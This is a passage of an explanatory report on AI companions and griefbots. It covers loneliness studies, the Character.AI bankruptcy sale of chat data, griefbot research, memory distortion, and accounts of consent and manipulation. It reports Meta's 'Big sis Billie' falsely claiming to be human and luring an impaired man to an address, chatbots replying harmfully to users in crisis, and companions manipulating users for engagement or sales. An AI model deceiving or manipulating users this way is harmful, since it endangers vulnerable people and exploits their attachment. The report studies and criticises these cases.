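Many of the same users say that their companions helped them. The Li in Sixth Tone's report began talking to a character from the video game *Genshin Impact* to relieve stress at college, and was soon talking to him for more than five hours a day. She credits him with pulling her out of self-doubt. In *Crackdown on AI Lovers Ignites Heartbreak in China*, Siu, Osawa and Yang describe a 15-year-old in Shanghai who turned to a Doubao companion because she was lonely. Song Wenxin, a designer interviewed for ABC News' report, relied on AI when she moved to Chengdu for her first job, where she had no friends her own age and needed "someone experienced who could tolerate me".

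Experiments suggest that companions can relieve loneliness, at least for a while. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), by De Freitas and other researchers, found that talking with an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking with another person, and more than watching videos. Participants who talked with a companion based on GPT-4 for 15 minutes a day over a week also felt less lonely. The benefit came largely from feeling heard, which may be why people value companions that let them talk at length about small things. A student quoted by The Star said she could tell her AI boyfriend "absolutely any tiny little thing".

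The longer studies are less encouraging. The trial by Kirk and colleagues found no measurable benefit to emotional or social health after a month with a warmer model. In another study, people who gave up AI assistants for two weeks became less lonely. These results are compatible with the first ones because the studies measured different things. A conversation can comfort someone tonight without changing how lonely they are next month, and it may take up an evening they could have spent with a friend. The people in the longer studies had not chosen a companion app to cope with loneliness, so their results may not apply to someone like Song, who had just arrived in a city where she knew nobody her age.

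None of these experiments shows that a companion must be tailored to a user to help them. GPT-4 with a sympathetic manner was enough to help, which is consistent with the finding that people can feel known by a model that remembers nothing about them. Flourish also shows that a company can comfort users without begging them to stay.

### Selling it

On October 12, 2026, Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, filed in Delaware for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company keep operating while a US court supervises its reorganization or sale. The court notice in the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) lists the filing as case 26-11603. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reports that the chief executive blamed legal, regulatory and operational problems. The company told users in *An Update on Character.ai*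 (2026) that it would wind the platform down if no suitable buyer came forward.

Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, incorporated in Delaware on November 13, won the bankruptcy auction for Character.AI's app, brand and AI models. The company puts the bid at more than $32 million in cash and other consideration. The cash part is $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Character.AI had tried to keep the buyer's backers secret, but the judge made it name them. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*.

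Character.ai's new owner will receive users' accounts, characters and chat histories if the court approves the sale at a hearing on December 7 and 8. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company says that it is not selling user data to a data buyer, and that the transfer lets people continue their chats without interruption. The sale excludes the accounts of users under 18 and the data attached to them. The company expects to complete the sale around December 31.

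State attorneys general object to the sale because, by their count, the data includes the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. In the fall, 39 states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for handling user data. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found none of them in the 48-page form that the company gave bidders. Later in November, 42 attorneys general moved to block the sale. Excluding minors' accounts answers part of their complaint, but the company can exclude only the accounts it knows belong to minors, and the exclusion does not protect the roughly 19 million other American accounts.

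Users who distrust the new owner can export their data or delete their accounts. Deleting an account means losing the character, so users attached to one have a reason to accept a buyer they know nothing about. Those who stay can't be sure of keeping the same companion either. The buyer gets the models and could change them, add advertising or write new instructions for every character. Disney is paying $20 million to license some of the company's technology and other intellectual property, and it plans to hire most of the staff. The people who know how the characters work may therefore leave just as the new owner takes over.

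The sale shows how a persona's purpose can change while the persona stays the same. A character might have the same name and chat history in January as in December, but belong to a new owner with different plans for its users.

### Deaths and lawsuits

The legal problems that Character.AI cited include lawsuits by families who said its chatbots had driven their children to self-harm or suicide. The best-known case concerns Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida who died by suicide in 2024. He had formed a romantic and sexual relationship with a character modeled on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleged that the company had built a product that fostered dependence in children and had failed to protect them.

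In May 2025, a federal judge allowed most of Garcia's case to proceed, without deciding whether her claims were true. In January 2026, Character.AI and its co-defendant Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology, agreed to settle her case and several others. No jury heard the evidence, so the claim that a chatbot caused Setzer's death remains an allegation. His attachment to the character is much better documented, because their conversations survive.

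Deaths alone cannot show how dangerous the app is. Among millions of teenagers, some will take their own lives whatever software they use, and distressed teenagers may be more likely to seek out a companion app. Measuring the added risk would require comparing users with similar teenagers who did not use the app. Chat records can at least show whether the character responded to signs of danger as a careful person would. De Freitas and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a small percentage of companion users disclosed a mental health crisis and the chatbots often replied inadequately or harmfully.

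Unproven allegations can still influence policy. Yolanda Ma, an AI governance expert quoted by ABC News, cited American suicides as an example of the problems that China's rules aim to prevent. Users such as Bagel Su may therefore have lost their companions partly because of deaths linked to an app they had never used.

Character.AI's characters are only partly tailored to each user. One user writes a character and many others can talk to it, so Setzer talked to a persona that nobody had designed for him. But a character draws on what a user has written earlier in the chat, so a long romantic exchange can make a shared character more personal, even if neither its author nor the company intends it.

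Meta's "Big sis Billie" was even less tailored. Meta had originally created the character with the celebrity Kendall Jenner and offered it to the public. In August 2025, Reuters reported the death of Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old from New Jersey whose thinking had been impaired since a stroke. He had been chatting with Billie on Facebook Messenger, and the conversation turned romantic. Billie repeatedly assured him that she was real, invited him to visit and gave him an address in New York. He fell on his way to catch a train, injured his head and neck, and died three days later.

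Reuters based its account on a transcript that his family provided, so the evidence of what the chatbot wrote is strong. The transcript leaves little doubt that he was traveling because of a false belief the chatbot had encouraged. His fall was an accident, and whether Meta is legally responsible for it is a separate question. Targets of voice-clone fraud also act on false beliefs, but in this case no criminal was involved, and the character came from the company that ran the service.

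Billie got Wongbandue, a vulnerable man, to pack a suitcase by flirting with him and claiming to be human. This did not require a profile of him or a familiar voice, and rules that covered only personalized companions would not have applied to Billie.

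## What happens when the persona is a dead relative or partner?

A griefbot is an AI simulation of a dead person, made for people who knew them. Unlike Meta's Billie, which did not imitate anyone in Wongbandue's life, a griefbot starts from affection that the person earned while alive. In two small studies from 2026, most people who talked with one welcomed the experience, even when the software got facts wrong. Neither study measured whether their grief eased. A griefbot can also make up anecdotes in the person's voice, and the only one who could have denied them is no longer alive.

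### How people make one

After Roman Mazurenko died suddenly in November 2015, his friend Eugenia Kuyda, who later founded Replika, built a chatbot from thousands of their Telegram messages. She used a neural network that had also learned from more than 30 million lines of Russian text. Today's language models already write fluently in almost any style, so the maker mainly has to describe the person. A typical build has four steps:

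1. The maker gathers what the person left behind. CBS News' *AI companies are creating "generative ghosts" of deceased loved ones* lists emails, photos and voice recordings. Relatives can fill gaps by writing down what they remember.
2. A description of the person goes into the model's instructions, covering their temper, favorite phrases and history with the user. If there is a large archive, software can search it before each reply and give the model the relevant passages.
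3. If the service offers speech, the maker uploads a recording and the software clones the voice.
4. The user talks with the result and corrects it.

The maker also has to decide how closely the model should stick to the archive. Strict limits keep the answers authentic but repetitive. Looser limits keep the conversation going, but the model then gives the dead person opinions and stories they never had.

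For *Remember You*, Li and Lan (2026) interviewed 26 people in China who had done much of the work of creating a persona themselves. One woman wrote a timeline of how she and her boyfriend had met and fallen in love. A man entered phrases his friend used to repeat. Another woman gave the chatbot her grandmother's warm memories, youthful regrets and illnesses, but left out anything that might shame the family. When a reply sounded wrong, users tended to correct it and carry on. One told the simulation of her father that he had never talked to her that way. The resulting persona reflects one person's view of the deceased, and another relative with the same photographs might have created a different one.

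A person can also help make their own simulation. James Vlahos interviewed his father after the father's cancer diagnosis and turned the interviews into a program called Dadbot. His company, HereAfter AI, later let people record their life stories so that relatives could ask questions and hear answers in the recorded voice. People who take part can choose the topics, correct mistakes and leave out subjects such as a divorce. A simulation built after someone's death depends on what the survivors have, and a mother's texts to her daughter don't show how she talked to her husband. But cooperation doesn't guarantee accuracy. If the software generates new sentences as well as playing recordings, the person agreed to be imitated without hearing the result.

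### What is on sale

The programmer Jason Rohrer created Project December, which originally ran on OpenAI's GPT-3. The service became famous in 2021 through Joshua Barbeau, who used it to talk with a simulation of his dead fiancée. OpenAI reportedly cut off the service's access to its models for breaking safety guidelines, and Project December moved to its own software. By 2024 it was selling text conversations with simulations of anyone, living or dead, for a small fee.

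Marketplace's *Talking with AI ghosts of loved ones* (2026) describes a growing market, but individual services can be short-lived. HereAfter AI, which sold subscriptions, has been offline since August 2026. Many mourners don't need a specialized service. Of Li and Lan's 26 interviewees, 17 had used the general chatbot Doubao, and others had used DeepSeek or ChatGPT.

Li and Lan published their study before Doubao shut down its user-made characters. They don't report how many participants had used that feature, but the closure may have ended some conversations with simulated grandmothers.

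### What users report

Li and Lan recruited people who had used a griefbot for at least a month, through social media groups where users discuss digital mourning. The interviewees were 17 to 40 years old and had used their griefbots for between one month and two years. Half had simulated a grandparent, seven had simulated a parent, and only one had lost a partner. Each interview was an audio call of 40 minutes to an hour.

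Many users valued having somewhere private to grieve. When one woman told a friend how much she missed her grandfather, the friend replied that what was done was done and she had to move forward. A chatbot was available at any hour, and users didn't have to worry about wearing it out. Another woman called hers a crutch that could support her for a moment.

Some used it to say things they had never managed to say. One woman felt guilty for having thought, while her grandmother was suffering, that death might be kinder. She phoned the simulated grandmother and felt forgiven. "I know it is not real," she told the researchers, but she felt better. Her case suggests that an openly artificial persona can affect someone who loved the original. Experiments with cloned voices of lecturers and online creators could not test this.

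Users worried about depending on the simulations. One man feared getting hurt again if he came to treat the simulation as his friend. Mistakes sometimes reminded people that they were talking to software, but when the simulation of one man's uncle forgot things, the man blamed his uncle's age.

The comfort may depend little on accuracy, according to *AI 'ghosts' can comfort mourners* (Hulick, 2026), which reported on a small study at the University of Colorado Boulder. In that study, *Designing Conversations with the Dead* (Manning, Sullivan and colleagues, 2026), 16 people described someone they had lost, including the person's character and way of talking. A researcher entered each description into GPT-4 and relayed its replies through Zoom's text chat, usually with light edits. Each participant had two conversations of about 20 minutes, in random order. In one, the chatbot wrote as the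 dead person, and in the other it wrote about them in the third person, like a family archivist.

Most participants found the first-person version closer and more vivid. One said it gave her the closure she had needed "so bad". Another preferred the third-person version because it felt less like impersonation, and called the first-person one "almost too real".

Tone mattered more than factual accuracy. One man's chatbot got his stepfather's background right but used a greeting his stepfather never would have, and the man couldn't get back into the conversation. One woman said her grandmother would have called her "mija" but not used the other Spanish phrases GPT-4 chose. Another woman recognized her grandmother in the third-person version because it lectured her, as her grandmother used to.

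A short description and a capable model may be enough to create this sense of recognition. One participant was struck by the question "Are you taking care of your heart, not just everyone else's?" and wondered where it had come from, though it would suit many adults. Mediums have long used remarks that listeners can fit to their own lives. In *Chatting with the Dead*, Fabry and Alfano (2024) compare griefbots with spiritualism and with a much older ritual, discussed by the Confucian philosopher Xunzi, in which a living person impersonated the dead.

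Writing in the third person did not reliably create distance. Several participants began calling the archivist "grandma" or "grandpa" as soon as it introduced itself. One man wasn't sure he was on the right path in life and asked his grandfather, whom he trusted, what he would say. GPT-4 wrote an answer in the third person, based on a short description of the grandfather, and the man accepted it, saying "That sounds like him." Neither study tracked whether people acted on such advice, so griefbots' influence on decisions remains unmeasured.

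In the Boulder sample, ten of the 16 participants chose a grandparent, nobody chose a partner, and only two had lost the person within the past year. The paper also describes some details inconsistently, calling the same woman's loved one her grandmother, her mother and her sister in different places. The individual stories therefore need some caution, although the general finding about tone rests on many conversations.

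### Does it help people grieve?

Most of Li and Lan's interviewees said their griefbot brought emotional relief. But Li and Lan acknowledge that recruiting online may have attracted people who were open to the technology. The study also required one month of use, which would have excluded anyone who hated their griefbot and quit after a week. These users may also be unusual, since *AI ghosts are a ‘tool of our age.’* (Beauchemin, 2026) reports a survey in which most Canadians said they would not use a griefbot to heal the pain of losing their partner.

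Neither study had a comparison group or followed people over time. The Boulder participants had a single session, and the Fudan interviewees looked back on their own use. Grief usually changes over months anyway, so someone who feels better after six months with a griefbot might have felt better without it. Li and Lan write that the long-term clinical effects remain unclear and call for research that connects the design of these systems with clinical care.

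They expect the least harm when people treat the griefbot as a supplement and keep in mind what it is. They worry more about people who can't disengage or who use it to avoid facing the death. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the interviews can't test it. The Boulder participants had similar worries, mostly about other people. One woman found her own conversation meaningful but feared for her brother, who was still asking months later how the dead woman could have done this to him. She thought he might become addicted to looking for an answer.

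In an experiment by Albers and Hassenzahl (2024), conversations with a chatbot designed for discussing death in general reduced anxiety about death. Some accounts cite the experiment as evidence for griefbots, but it provides little evidence about what happens when a widow talks every night to a simulation of her husband.

### Memories of things that never happened

Helena Ward, a philosopher at Oxford, argues in "Conversational AIs and Mnemonic Distortion" (*Philosophy & Technology*, November 2026) that these systems can change how people remember the dead. SmarterArticles' *The Dead Did Not Say That* (2026) describes her argument. In mnemonic distortion, false material from the simulation enters a user's memory of the dead person and later helps shape their idea of that person. At worst, it replaces their earlier memories.

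A griefbot may repeat something the dead person wrote, guess at their views, or invent a reply entirely. All of these replies come in the same style and from the same apparent speaker, which Ward calls boundary conflation. She compares this to reading a biography of an author the reader knows well. Because the familiar passages are correct, the reader also believes the new ones, and nothing on the page shows which of those the biographer made up.

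Ward adds that people overestimate the accuracy of language models, tend to trust a source that responds over one that doesn't, and may think less clearly while grieving. Users who want only closeness, not information, aren't much better protected from being misled, because someone who asks a simulated father about today's news will still come away with a belief about what their real father would have thought.

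The Boulder findings strengthen this argument. If people judge a griefbot by its tone, and a model can get the tone right from a short description, then how much a story sounds like Grandma is poor evidence that it happened.

The Fudan study includes a case close to what Ward describes. A 29-year-old woman showed an old photograph to the simulation of her maternal grandmother. The simulation replied with a story about a windy day when the woman had refused to wear her scarf and had wrapped it around her grandmother's neck instead. The woman couldn't remember this and could no longer ask her grandmother. "Does this memory actually exist and I just forgot," she wondered, or had the software invented it?

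The model may have generated a story to fit the picture. But the woman was still asking where the story came from, so she had doubts rather than a false memory. If she had accepted the story, she would have had no reason to tell the researchers it was strange. Interviews are therefore bad at detecting false memories that people have already accepted. A better test would record people's memories before they used a griefbot and compare them with their memories several months later.

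Experiments without griefbots support part of the mechanism. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), 200 people watched a video of a crime and then answered questions, five of them misleading. A chatbot that generated its own replies produced more false memories than a survey with the same misleading questions. This suggests that conversation itself can make people more likely to remember a false detail as true. The researchers planted the errors on purpose, whereas a griefbot's errors are accidental, and a stranger's crime is easier to misremember than one's own childhood. But a griefbot may repeat its errors for months, in the voice of someone the user loves.

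### Photographs and family stories

Ward accepts that people misremember the dead without AI. In Scientific American's *How Well Can We Remember Someone's Life after They Die?*, a memory scientist writes that memories of a dead loved one can be as flawed as any others. Bernstein, Nourkova and Loftus (2008), in *From Individual Memories to Oral History*, examine how errors in personal memory can enter the shared record of the past. Ward claims only that a griefbot adds a distinctive risk, because users did not write the new material and can't easily check it.

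She contrasts griefbots with photographs, which make no new claims about the person. But even unedited photographs show only part of a person's life. Families tend to take pictures at weddings and on beaches, and years later the beach may be easier to remember than the arguments. In an experiment described by the Deccan Herald, 200 volunteers looked at 24 images and then saw either the same images again or versions altered or animated with AI. Those who saw the originals twice had a few false memories, and those who saw altered versions had significantly more. Animating an old portrait may therefore carry some of the same risk as talking to a griefbot.

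Family stories come closer to griefbots because they add new claims. A sister may tell her brother a story about their father so often that he comes to remember the event, although he was at school that day. The philosopher Pii Telakivi argues that conversational AI belongs in its own category, as a "quasi-social" partner in shared remembering. People can reminisce with it, as they can with a sister. But the sister may have been there, her brother knows that he is hearing her version, and an aunt can contradict her. A griefbot's version appears to come from their father, who would normally have the final word on what he said, and the griefbot can supply new stories every evening.

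Some of the changes in the Fudan study came from the users rather than the software. One woman said she would gradually forget her father's stern side because she didn't want him to be like that. Eulogies idealize people in the same way. Another woman said talking with the simulation had deepened her memories of her grandmother, although the chatbot may mostly have repeated what she had entered. The invented walk in the wind is a different problem from idealizing a father, because it depends on a machine that makes things up.

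Ward holds that the risk depends on design. A griefbot could play only real recordings, as HereAfter AI's recorded answers show, or mark which replies quote the person and which are guesses. Marking might help people who want to check a story, but users can easily ignore how a system is presented, as some Boulder participants did when they called an archivist "grandpa". Marks would also interrupt the natural rhythm that participants wanted, so a company that measures success by how real the conversation feels would have a reason to leave them out.

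### Three invented services and the real record

In 2024, Tomasz Hollanek and Katarzyna Nowaczyk-Basińska of the University of Cambridge published three scenarios about imaginary companies. The university summarized them for the public.

In the MaNana scenario, a woman named Bianca uploads her late grandmother's texts and voice messages to an app. She can't afford the 50-euro monthly subscription, so she accepts a free version with advertisements. While she is cooking carbonara from her grandmother's recipe, the simulated grandmother advises her to order it from a delivery service. Bianca feels that she has disrespected her grandmother's memory. She would like to say goodbye properly, but the app only lets her delete her own account, not the simulation.

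Bianca notices this advertisement because her grandmother would never have said it. She might not have noticed a recommendation for the brand of pasta her grandmother always bought. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska present MaNana as a hypothetical service that existing technology and law would allow.

Paren't is about a dying mother who leaves a simulation of herself to help her eight-year-old son grieve. The simulation helps at first, but as it adapts to him, it starts to suggest that they will soon meet in person. The nearest real example is an advertisement for the avatar app 2wai, which faced a backlash in November 2025 for showing a boy who keeps talking to his dead grandmother through the app. The advertisement shows that a company wanted to sell such simulations to families, but not how a real child would respond to one. Li and Lan's study doesn't show that either, because their youngest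 interviewee was 17 and had simulated a celebrity.

In the scenario about Stay, an older parent secretly pays for a 20-year subscription to a simulation meant to comfort the family. One adult child ignores it and gets a stream of emails in the parent's voice. Another talks with it until the conversations become exhausting, then feels guilty about what will happen to it. The children can't suspend it without breaking the contract their parent signed, and ScienceAlert asks whether they are allowed to opt out.

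Real services have more visibly had the opposite problem of simulations becoming unavailable. HereAfter AI closed, a decision by OpenAI forced Project December to suspend its service for a time, and Doubao withdrew its characters. A family may be more likely to lose a simulation it wants than to get stuck with one it doesn't. Both problems arise because the company's contract and finances determine how long the simulation lasts.

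Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska recommend that providers admit only adults, make clear what the system is and offer a respectful way to retire it. They also want consent from both the person simulated and the people who will talk with the simulation. Requiring the second group's consent would have protected the children in the Stay scenario, whose parent agreed to everything on their behalf.

### A continuing bond or a replacement

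Defenders of griefbots often draw on the theory of continuing bonds, which Klass, Silverman and Nickman set out in 1996. According to this theory, many healthy mourners keep up a relationship with the dead instead of detaching from them. They visit graves, talk to photographs and ask themselves what their father would have done. On this view, a griefbot is a more responsive way of doing something normal, and it may particularly help people whose friends are tired of hearing about their loss.

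Live Science's *AI griefbots could change how we mourn* describes how a woman called Roro made a chatbot connected with her late mother and released it for others to use. A friend then wrote to Roro that her mother would be proud of her. Roro broke down in tears and called the experience "incredibly healing". Making the chatbot may have helped her as much as talking with it. Writing letters that nobody will answer can help a mourner in a similar way.

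Critics doubt that the bond is still with the dead person. Nowaczyk-Basińska told Science News, in *Should we use AI to resurrect digital ‘ghosts’ of the dead?*, that griefbots create an illusion "as if death didn't occur". Other philosophers worry that a responsive simulation could replace the person in the user's life more easily than a photograph can. *Can Chatbots Preserve Our Relationships with the Dead?* imagines a company called Digital Souls, which contacts a bereaved relative about a chatbot the dead person had ordered. For a small monthly fee, the relative can have conversations that come to feel like the old relationship.

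The disagreement is about what a relationship requires. A griefbot might help preserve one if it is enough for the user to keep thinking about the person, caring about them and feeling close to them. But if the other person has to be able to disagree, change the subject or get hurt, the user has lost that relationship and may be starting a new one with a product. The Chinese user who recreated her former boyfriend came to value the attentive copy more than her memories of him. Her case doesn't prove that mourners will do the same, but it suggests that the concern about replacement is not only theoretical.

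Defenders can still reply that adults may choose their own comforts, including ones others find morbid. This defense applies only to the person making the choice, and only if the choice is real. Whether someone newly bereaved can validly consent is a separate difficulty.

### The person simulated and the rest of the family

Most people accept some duties toward the dead, such as keeping their secrets and following their wills. A mother who wrote thousands of affectionate texts did not thereby agree to let a persona based on her recommend restaurants after her death. Even explicit permission may be narrow. Someone who records childhood stories for their grandchildren has not necessarily agreed to a simulation that gives views on next year's election. Private messages also contain other people's confidences, so one person's consent may not cover everything in them.

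Relatives sometimes use a simulation to address others. *‘Digital resurrection’ leaves legal, moral questions to the living* (O’Grady, 2026) reports on a Harvard panel that included Stacey Wales, whose family created an AI-generated courtroom statement depicting her late brother. The family had to decide what his likeness would say, and they may have known his views well. But a face and a voice can make a family's best guess as persuasive as testimony, and the audience here included a court as well as people who loved him.

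Families can disagree about the simulation too. Manning and colleagues note that one relative may find comfort in a griefbot that another considers a violation of the dead person's dignity. Their participants asked who has the right to authorize a griefbot and whether other relatives should be able to talk with it. Two sisters could build rival versions of their mother that differ on whether she forgives an old quarrel.

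A woman can use a general chatbot to simulate her dead mother without asking anyone. She can leave out the stories her brother considers most important, play him a message in their mother's voice, or delete the simulation while he still wants it. He might prefer never to hear that voice again, but he can't close her account.

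## Can a person consent to influence from a persona built for them?

A woman who builds a simulation of her mother on a general chatbot has at least chosen it for herself. An adult who chooses this can consent to its effect on her, much as she can consent to a sad film. But her consent doesn't cover uses she never had in mind, such as selling products to her, and it becomes less reliable as she grows attached, because refusing becomes harder.

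### The usual conditions

Consent matters because it releases someone from a duty. Surgeons have a duty not to cut people open, but may operate on a patient who has agreed to it. Most thinking about when consent is valid comes from medicine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes valid consent as sufficiently capacitated (the person is able to make the decision), informed and voluntary. Research ethics adds that participants can withdraw later.

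According to Encyclopedia.com's entry *Informed Consent*, doctors have to disclose material risks, meaning those a reasonable patient needs to understand in order to decide, but not every risk. For a tailored persona, the material facts would include who runs it, what it stores, whether anyone earns money from the user's decisions, and whether the company can change or withdraw it. A provider could put all of this on one screen, but it would have more trouble describing what an adaptive persona will be like in a year.

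Few users could explain how a language model works, but they may not need to in order to consent to a persona's influence. Bromwich and Millum (2013) argue that researchers must disclose information mainly to avoid illegitimate control over a person's decision, which they regard as a form of fraud. On their view, someone can validly consent without understanding everything the researcher ought to disclose. By the same reasoning, a widower who skips the page on data storage may still validly consent to a clone of his wife's voice. But his consent is defective if the company hides the commission it earns on whatever the voice recommends, however carefully he reads.

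Consent must also be free of pressure. People usually download a companion app without anyone urging them to, so the pressure tends to come later, from the persona. The philosophers Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a patient who takes a drug because the doctor will be upset otherwise. The patient could refuse but finds it awkward, which the philosophers call manipulation. A companion that sounds hurt when its user declines an upgrade puts the user in a similar position.

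Withdrawing consent is easy in that most apps have a delete button, but Character.AI's users can escape its new owner only by giving up their characters. A painful exit doesn't by itself make consent invalid, since a patient who leaves a drug trial may also lose something valuable. The problem with a companion is that the company may profit from making the loss feel worse, and can adjust the persona to do so.

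### Three accounts of manipulation

Medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation undermines consent. They agree much less about which influences are manipulative, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out. Three accounts of manipulation have different implications for tailored personas.

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence, which people aren't aware of and couldn't easily discover. This separates it from persuasion, which openly offers reasons, and from coercion, which openly removes every acceptable alternative. The paper treats the damage to people's autonomy as more serious than any money they lose. A chatbot that secretly adjusts its replies to someone's heart rate fits this definition of manipulation well.

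Robert Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996) compares the manipulator to someone operating a machine with three levers: belief, desire and emotion. Each has an ideal. Beliefs should be true, for example, and emotions should suit the situation. A manipulator tries to move someone's beliefs, desires or emotions away from what the manipulator considers ideal. An advertiser might lead a viewer to think a car will bring him youth and sex appeal. Manipulation doesn't have to be secret on this account, so an obvious guilt trip can be manipulative if the person who starts it thinks the guilt is undeserved.

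In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk argues that manipulators choose a method to get someone to do, think or feel something, and disregard whether it shows that person any reasons for it. He originally called such influence "careless", but changed the word to "indifferent" in *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024) because readers pictured lazy people, and many manipulators plan carefully. Even sound arguments can be manipulative on this account. Klenk discusses a politician who gives voters good reasons only because she expects this to win the election, and who doesn't care whether they are true.

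### A user who knows the voice is artificial

Suppose the film company tells the widower that software produces his late wife's voice, that the company supplied the software and that it profits if he renews. He hears her recommend the annual plan, and he renews.

On the hidden-influence account, this isn't manipulation if he also understands how the voice affects him, because he can then allow for that effect as he would with any sales pitch. Defenders of the account can add that other terms already cover open influence. If he couldn't resist the voice, the company coerced him, and if he could, he acted on a bad reason of his own. But a label saying "artificial voice" may leave a lot hidden. For example, the company might have tested ten phrases in her voice and kept the one that made customers like him renew most often.

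Klenk thinks people can be manipulated even when nothing is hidden. He imagines Zaire, an expert in online marketing who has never planned to have children. As her 30th birthday approaches, she sees more and more ads for baby products. She knows exactly why they appear and tries to ignore them, yet she begins to doubt her decision. Klenk considers her manipulated and finds it especially troubling that the ads work despite her expertise. He also objects that, on the view that manipulation must be hidden, a salesman who plays on a customer's pride stops manipulating as soon as the customer notices. Governments might then conclude that they should educate customers instead of restraining salesmen.

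On Noggle's 1996 account, whether the company is manipulating the widower depends on what the voice makes him feel. He may feel guilty about disappointing his wife, although she will never know whether he renewed. If the company knows this and uses his guilt to get him to renew, it is manipulating him. But if he just enjoys hearing her and thinks the enjoyment is worth $96, his feelings fit the facts and the company isn't manipulating him.

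He might also decide that he shouldn't renew and then do it anyway. Nobody has tricked him, so the 1996 account handles this case poorly. In 2025, Noggle proposed that manipulative pressure works by getting people to act against their own better judgment, which is a mistake even when all their beliefs are true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether all manipulative pressure works this way. A lonely man may give in because keeping the peace with his companion matters most to him, in which case he isn't acting against his better judgment.

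On Klenk's account, whether the company acted manipulatively depends on why it used the voice. If it used the voice to increase renewals, and would have done so whether or not this helped him see any reason to renew, it acted manipulatively even if he refuses. The same choice could be innocent if he were hard of hearing and understood his wife's voice better than any other.

Klenk's account also covers personas that nobody designed. Noggle's 1996 definition is hard to apply to a companion that has drifted toward a dead wife's phrases, because the companion has no opinion about which feelings are appropriate. On Klenk's account, a system manipulates people if it has a function, such as keeping them engaged, and showing them reasons plays no part in how it selects its output. He admits that the account could class too much generative AI as manipulative. He also thinks manipulation is often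 permissible, as when parents steer small children who can't yet grasp the reasons.

Klenk's account is the most practical of the three for judging companies, because an investigator can look at how a company tested and selected a voice. It helps little in judging whether the user's decision was sound, because Klenk defines acting manipulatively but not being manipulated. Noggle's accounts are more useful for that, though they require knowing what the user felt and believed.

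### Knowing without being protected

In the 1960s, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple chatbot that imitated a psychotherapist. His secretary had watched him work on it for months and knew it was only a program, but after a few exchanges with it, she asked him to leave the room.

*Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) retells this story to show that people can respond socially to a machine without mistaking it for a person. The paper draws on a theory that sets two conditions for this response. The machine must give social cues, such as greetings or jokes, and it must seem to be the source of what it says, unlike a telephone, which only carries someone else's words. A machine can still meet both conditions when a notice says "I am an AI".

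The woman who felt forgiven by her simulated grandmother also knew it wasn't real, and the small hidden-sensing experiment offers similar evidence. But responding socially to a persona is very different from doing what it says. Weizenbaum's secretary wanted privacy with the program, but no one was trying to sell her anything.

Disclosure protects people best when the danger comes from a false belief. The truth about Meta's Billie might have kept Thongbue Wongbandue at home, and a mother about to send bail money needs to know that the caller isn't her son. The widower has no such false belief, but disclosure can still help him, for instance by letting him decide beforehand not to buy anything the voice recommends. However, when a company tells him the truth, it meets only one condition of consent and doesn't lessen his fondness for his wife.

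### Consent comes first and attachment later

Kirk and colleagues open their paper with a blogger's 2023 account of falling in love with an AI character without expecting or wanting to. The blogger had chatted for hours without breaks, came to prefer the character to almost everyone else, and felt "emotionally hijacked". The account is an example of what someone may fail to foresee when they start chatting with an AI character, though one case can't show how common the experience is.

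At sign-up, a user is agreeing to some enjoyable conversations and would lose nothing by refusing. Later, they can come to lose more by stopping even as they enjoy the conversations less, as seemed to happen with the warmer models in the month-long trial. They may then find it hard to leave an arrangement they would never have agreed to in advance.

People also marry without knowing what a divorce would feel like, and few conclude that this makes their consent invalid. But a spouse usually becomes attached too and suffers from a separation, which gives both partners a reason to be careful. The provider of an AI companion loses a subscription when a user leaves. Unlike a spouse, it can also study thousands of departures and change the persona in response.

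An attached user's continued consent is also hard to interpret. Kirk and colleagues argue that a relationship with an AI changes both what people want and how they judge whether they are getting it. A man who has spent every evening with a companion for a year may say that he has never been happier. His answer alone can't show whether he has discovered something about himself or the companion has taught him to expect less from other people. Dismissing his answer would be arrogant, since the same doubt applies to anyone who loves a spouse or a religion. Comparing his answer with what he hoped for when he began, or with what he thinks after two weeks away, would tell him more.

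### Agreeing to a persona and agreeing to its uses

A user may want a persona to remember her sister's illness so that she doesn't have to explain it every evening, but she may not want it to bring up the illness while recommending life insurance. The company would then be using the memory and the persona's sympathetic voice to sell to her, when she had agreed to their use only for comfort.

The philosopher Patricia Greenspan suggests that wrongful manipulation violates the terms of a relationship, which differ from one relationship to another. A customer expects a car dealer to try to sell her a car. But she would feel betrayed if she learned that a friend who had spent a year listening to her troubles was earning a commission on the car he recommended. Even if the advice were good and he liked her, she would have reason to reconsider everything he had told her.

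People expect a dealer to sell to them, but a companion app presents itself as a friend, so it can't assume the same permission. A general clause in its terms of service doesn't grant that permission either. Consent to use conversations "to improve the experience" could cover better recall, longer sessions or more effective advertising, and users may approve of only one of those. The clause also still applies when the app changes owners. People who confided in a Character.AI character last winter accepted that company's access to their secrets, but they had no chance to consider who would buy the company.

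Separating these uses is harder when a persona gives advice. If the widower asks the persona with his wife's voice about films, he wants a recommendation. The recommendation becomes selling when someone else's payment affects which film the persona picks, and he can't tell the difference by listening. He therefore needs to know about the payment when he gets the advice, as well as when he signs up.

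### The case for leaving adults alone

Adults let other people influence their feelings all the time, and often pay them to do it. They choose friends who cheer them up, novels that make them cry and therapists who know which subjects hurt. Nobody makes them show that a novel changed their outlook through sound argument. Someone who prefers an AI companion to being alone is making the same kind of choice, and forbidding it would be paternalistic because it would override their decision for their own good.

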